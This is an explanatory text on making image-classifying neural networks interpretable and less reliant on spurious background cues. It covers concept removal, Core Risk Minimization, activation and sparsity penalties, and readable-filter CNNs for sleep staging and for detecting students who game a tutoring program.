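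Designing a network so that concepts can be removed later helps only partly. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a network that predicts from a set of concepts. Engineers can delete a concept by setting every weight that involves it to zero, including the weights for its interactions with other concepts. The remaining concepts keep their relative contributions. This works if the spurious cue enters through a few concepts that people can identify. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) ties a concept to a fixed place in the network during training, so that engineers know what to delete. Even then, according to the paper, the deleted concept is likely to leave traces in the rest of the network.

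### Training a network to depend less on the background

Retraining avoids the problem of finding every filter that carries a cue, because it changes what the whole network learns. Singla and colleagues call their version Core Risk Minimization. It uses the Salient ImageNet annotations to make a mask for each training picture, with values near 1 where core filters respond and near 0 elsewhere. The network then learns from altered pictures:

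training picture = picture + noise × (1 − mask)

The noise makes the surroundings unreliable, so the network has to rely on the object. If no mask is available, the formula uses a mask of 1 everywhere, which amounts to ordinary training. Networks adapted too closely to the noise and did worse on clean pictures, so the researchers added noise to only about half of the training batches.

They also tried a penalty on the gradient outside the object:

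penalty = Σ over pixels [(1 − mask) × ∂(loss)/∂(pixel)]²

This discourages the network from reacting to small changes in the background, and it needs no noise. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, averaged over four training runs.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise on the background | Noise on the object | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
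| background noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Using both methods raised accuracy on pictures with noisy backgrounds by 12 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Background noise alone lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs of the standard training.

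The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the test used the same kind of noise as the training. A network trained on noisy backgrounds may have learned to tolerate noise there without depending any less on clean backgrounds. The gradient penalty alone, which involves no noise, gained only 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between runs. A better test would use natural photographs without the usual background, such as otters on land. Auditing the retrained network's filters would also help, since the results don't show whether the background filters have disappeared or merely lost influence.

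Retraining requires more information than removal does. Core Risk Minimization needs masks for about a million pictures, and the melanoma network's retraining worked only because the researchers already knew which artefacts to imitate.

### Training filters to be clear

Engineers can also try to make filters recognisable from the start. One way is to add a penalty on activations to the training objective:

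total loss = classification loss + λ × (average size of the non-zero activations)

The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is. Dreyer and colleagues trained several CNNs with this penalty on a small selection of ImageNet classes. They measured a filter's clarity by how similar its top images are to one another. In almost all cases, the filters became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout, with 40% of units switched off at random, also made filters clearer in VGG networks, but it made them more redundant and had little effect on ResNets.

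Longer training may have a similar effect. A ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes through the data had one filter for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. A version trained for 600 passes had a separate filter for the dog. The two training procedures may have differed in other ways, so the extra passes are only a likely cause.

Another approach is to reward filters for responding to a single class or a single part of an object. Raising class selectivity made every network in Leavitt and Morcos's study less accurate. A filter for one part, such as a wheel, could still serve several classes, so rewarding part filters might reduce accuracy less. It would also address the false alarms that made most part detectors fail the strict test in the AlexNet study.

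A sparse final layer leaves the filters as they are but limits how many of them can contribute to a class. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a common form of the constraint, in which the weights α_i on a network's features must satisfy

Σ |α_i| ≤ λ

A small λ pushes many weights to zero, which leaves fewer filters for a person to inspect. But training keeps filters according to how well they predict, so a sparse boat classifier might keep the water filter and drop the hull filter. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that showing each feature's contribution doesn't make the features meaningful, because they may still encode spurious correlations.

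Dreyer and colleagues, for example, had trained the melanoma network with the penalty on activations, and many of its filters were clear enough to label. Some filters that were both clear and influential responded to plasters and red skin. Making filters clear therefore made the mismatch easier to find but did not prevent it.

### Do the clear filters determine the output?

A network may have recognisable filters and still base its output on others. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, built a tool around a CNN that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The CNN's designers had meant its filters to resemble the wave shapes that technicians look for, such as sleep spindles, which are short bursts of fast waves. When technicians with less than five years' experience used the tool, their score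 rose from 56.75 to 60.59 out of 100, a borderline significant difference (P = 0.05). The tool's explanations apparently helped, but a technician's score cannot show whether the network's output depends on the spindle filters.

Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, removed this uncertainty by design. Their small CNN detects pupils who "game" a maths tutoring program, for instance by guessing until an answer is accepted. The input is a grid that records which of a set of features, such as "asked for help" or "similar answer", were present at each of five successive actions. Each filter covers three actions. Training pushes every weight towards 0 or 1 with the penalty

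Σ |w² − w|

which is 0 when a weight w is exactly 0 or 1 and 0.25 when it is 0.5. A finished filter is therefore a checklist. Other penalties discourage long checklists and combinations that cannot occur.

The network flags a pupil if the pupil's actions completely match at least one filter. If a filter has four 1s and the actions match three of them, the result is 3/4, which counts as no match. The finished network has no other learned weights, so the filters, which people can read, determine the whole output.

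An expert had earlier written 13 such patterns by hand. In one, a pupil looks for the hint that gives the answer away, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. The researchers could therefore measure both how well the network performed and whether it had learned the expert's patterns. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

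| Model | Kappa on new data |
|---|---|
| earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 |
| CNN with readable filters | 0.319 |
| the expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 |
| machine learning with features based on the expert's analysis | 0.376 |

The CNN performed almost as well as the expert's patterns but not as well as the best model, which is harder to interpret. The CNN's kappa on the training data was 0.541, so many of its checklists probably fit chance patterns in that data, although Pinto and Paquette conclude that it did not overfit.

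The CNN's output depends entirely on its 132 final filters, none of which matched any of the expert's patterns. The filters were also much longer, with 12 conditions on average compared with about five in the expert's patterns. Anyone can read a filter with 12 conditions and check whether it applies, but it is much harder to see why those conditions should indicate gaming.
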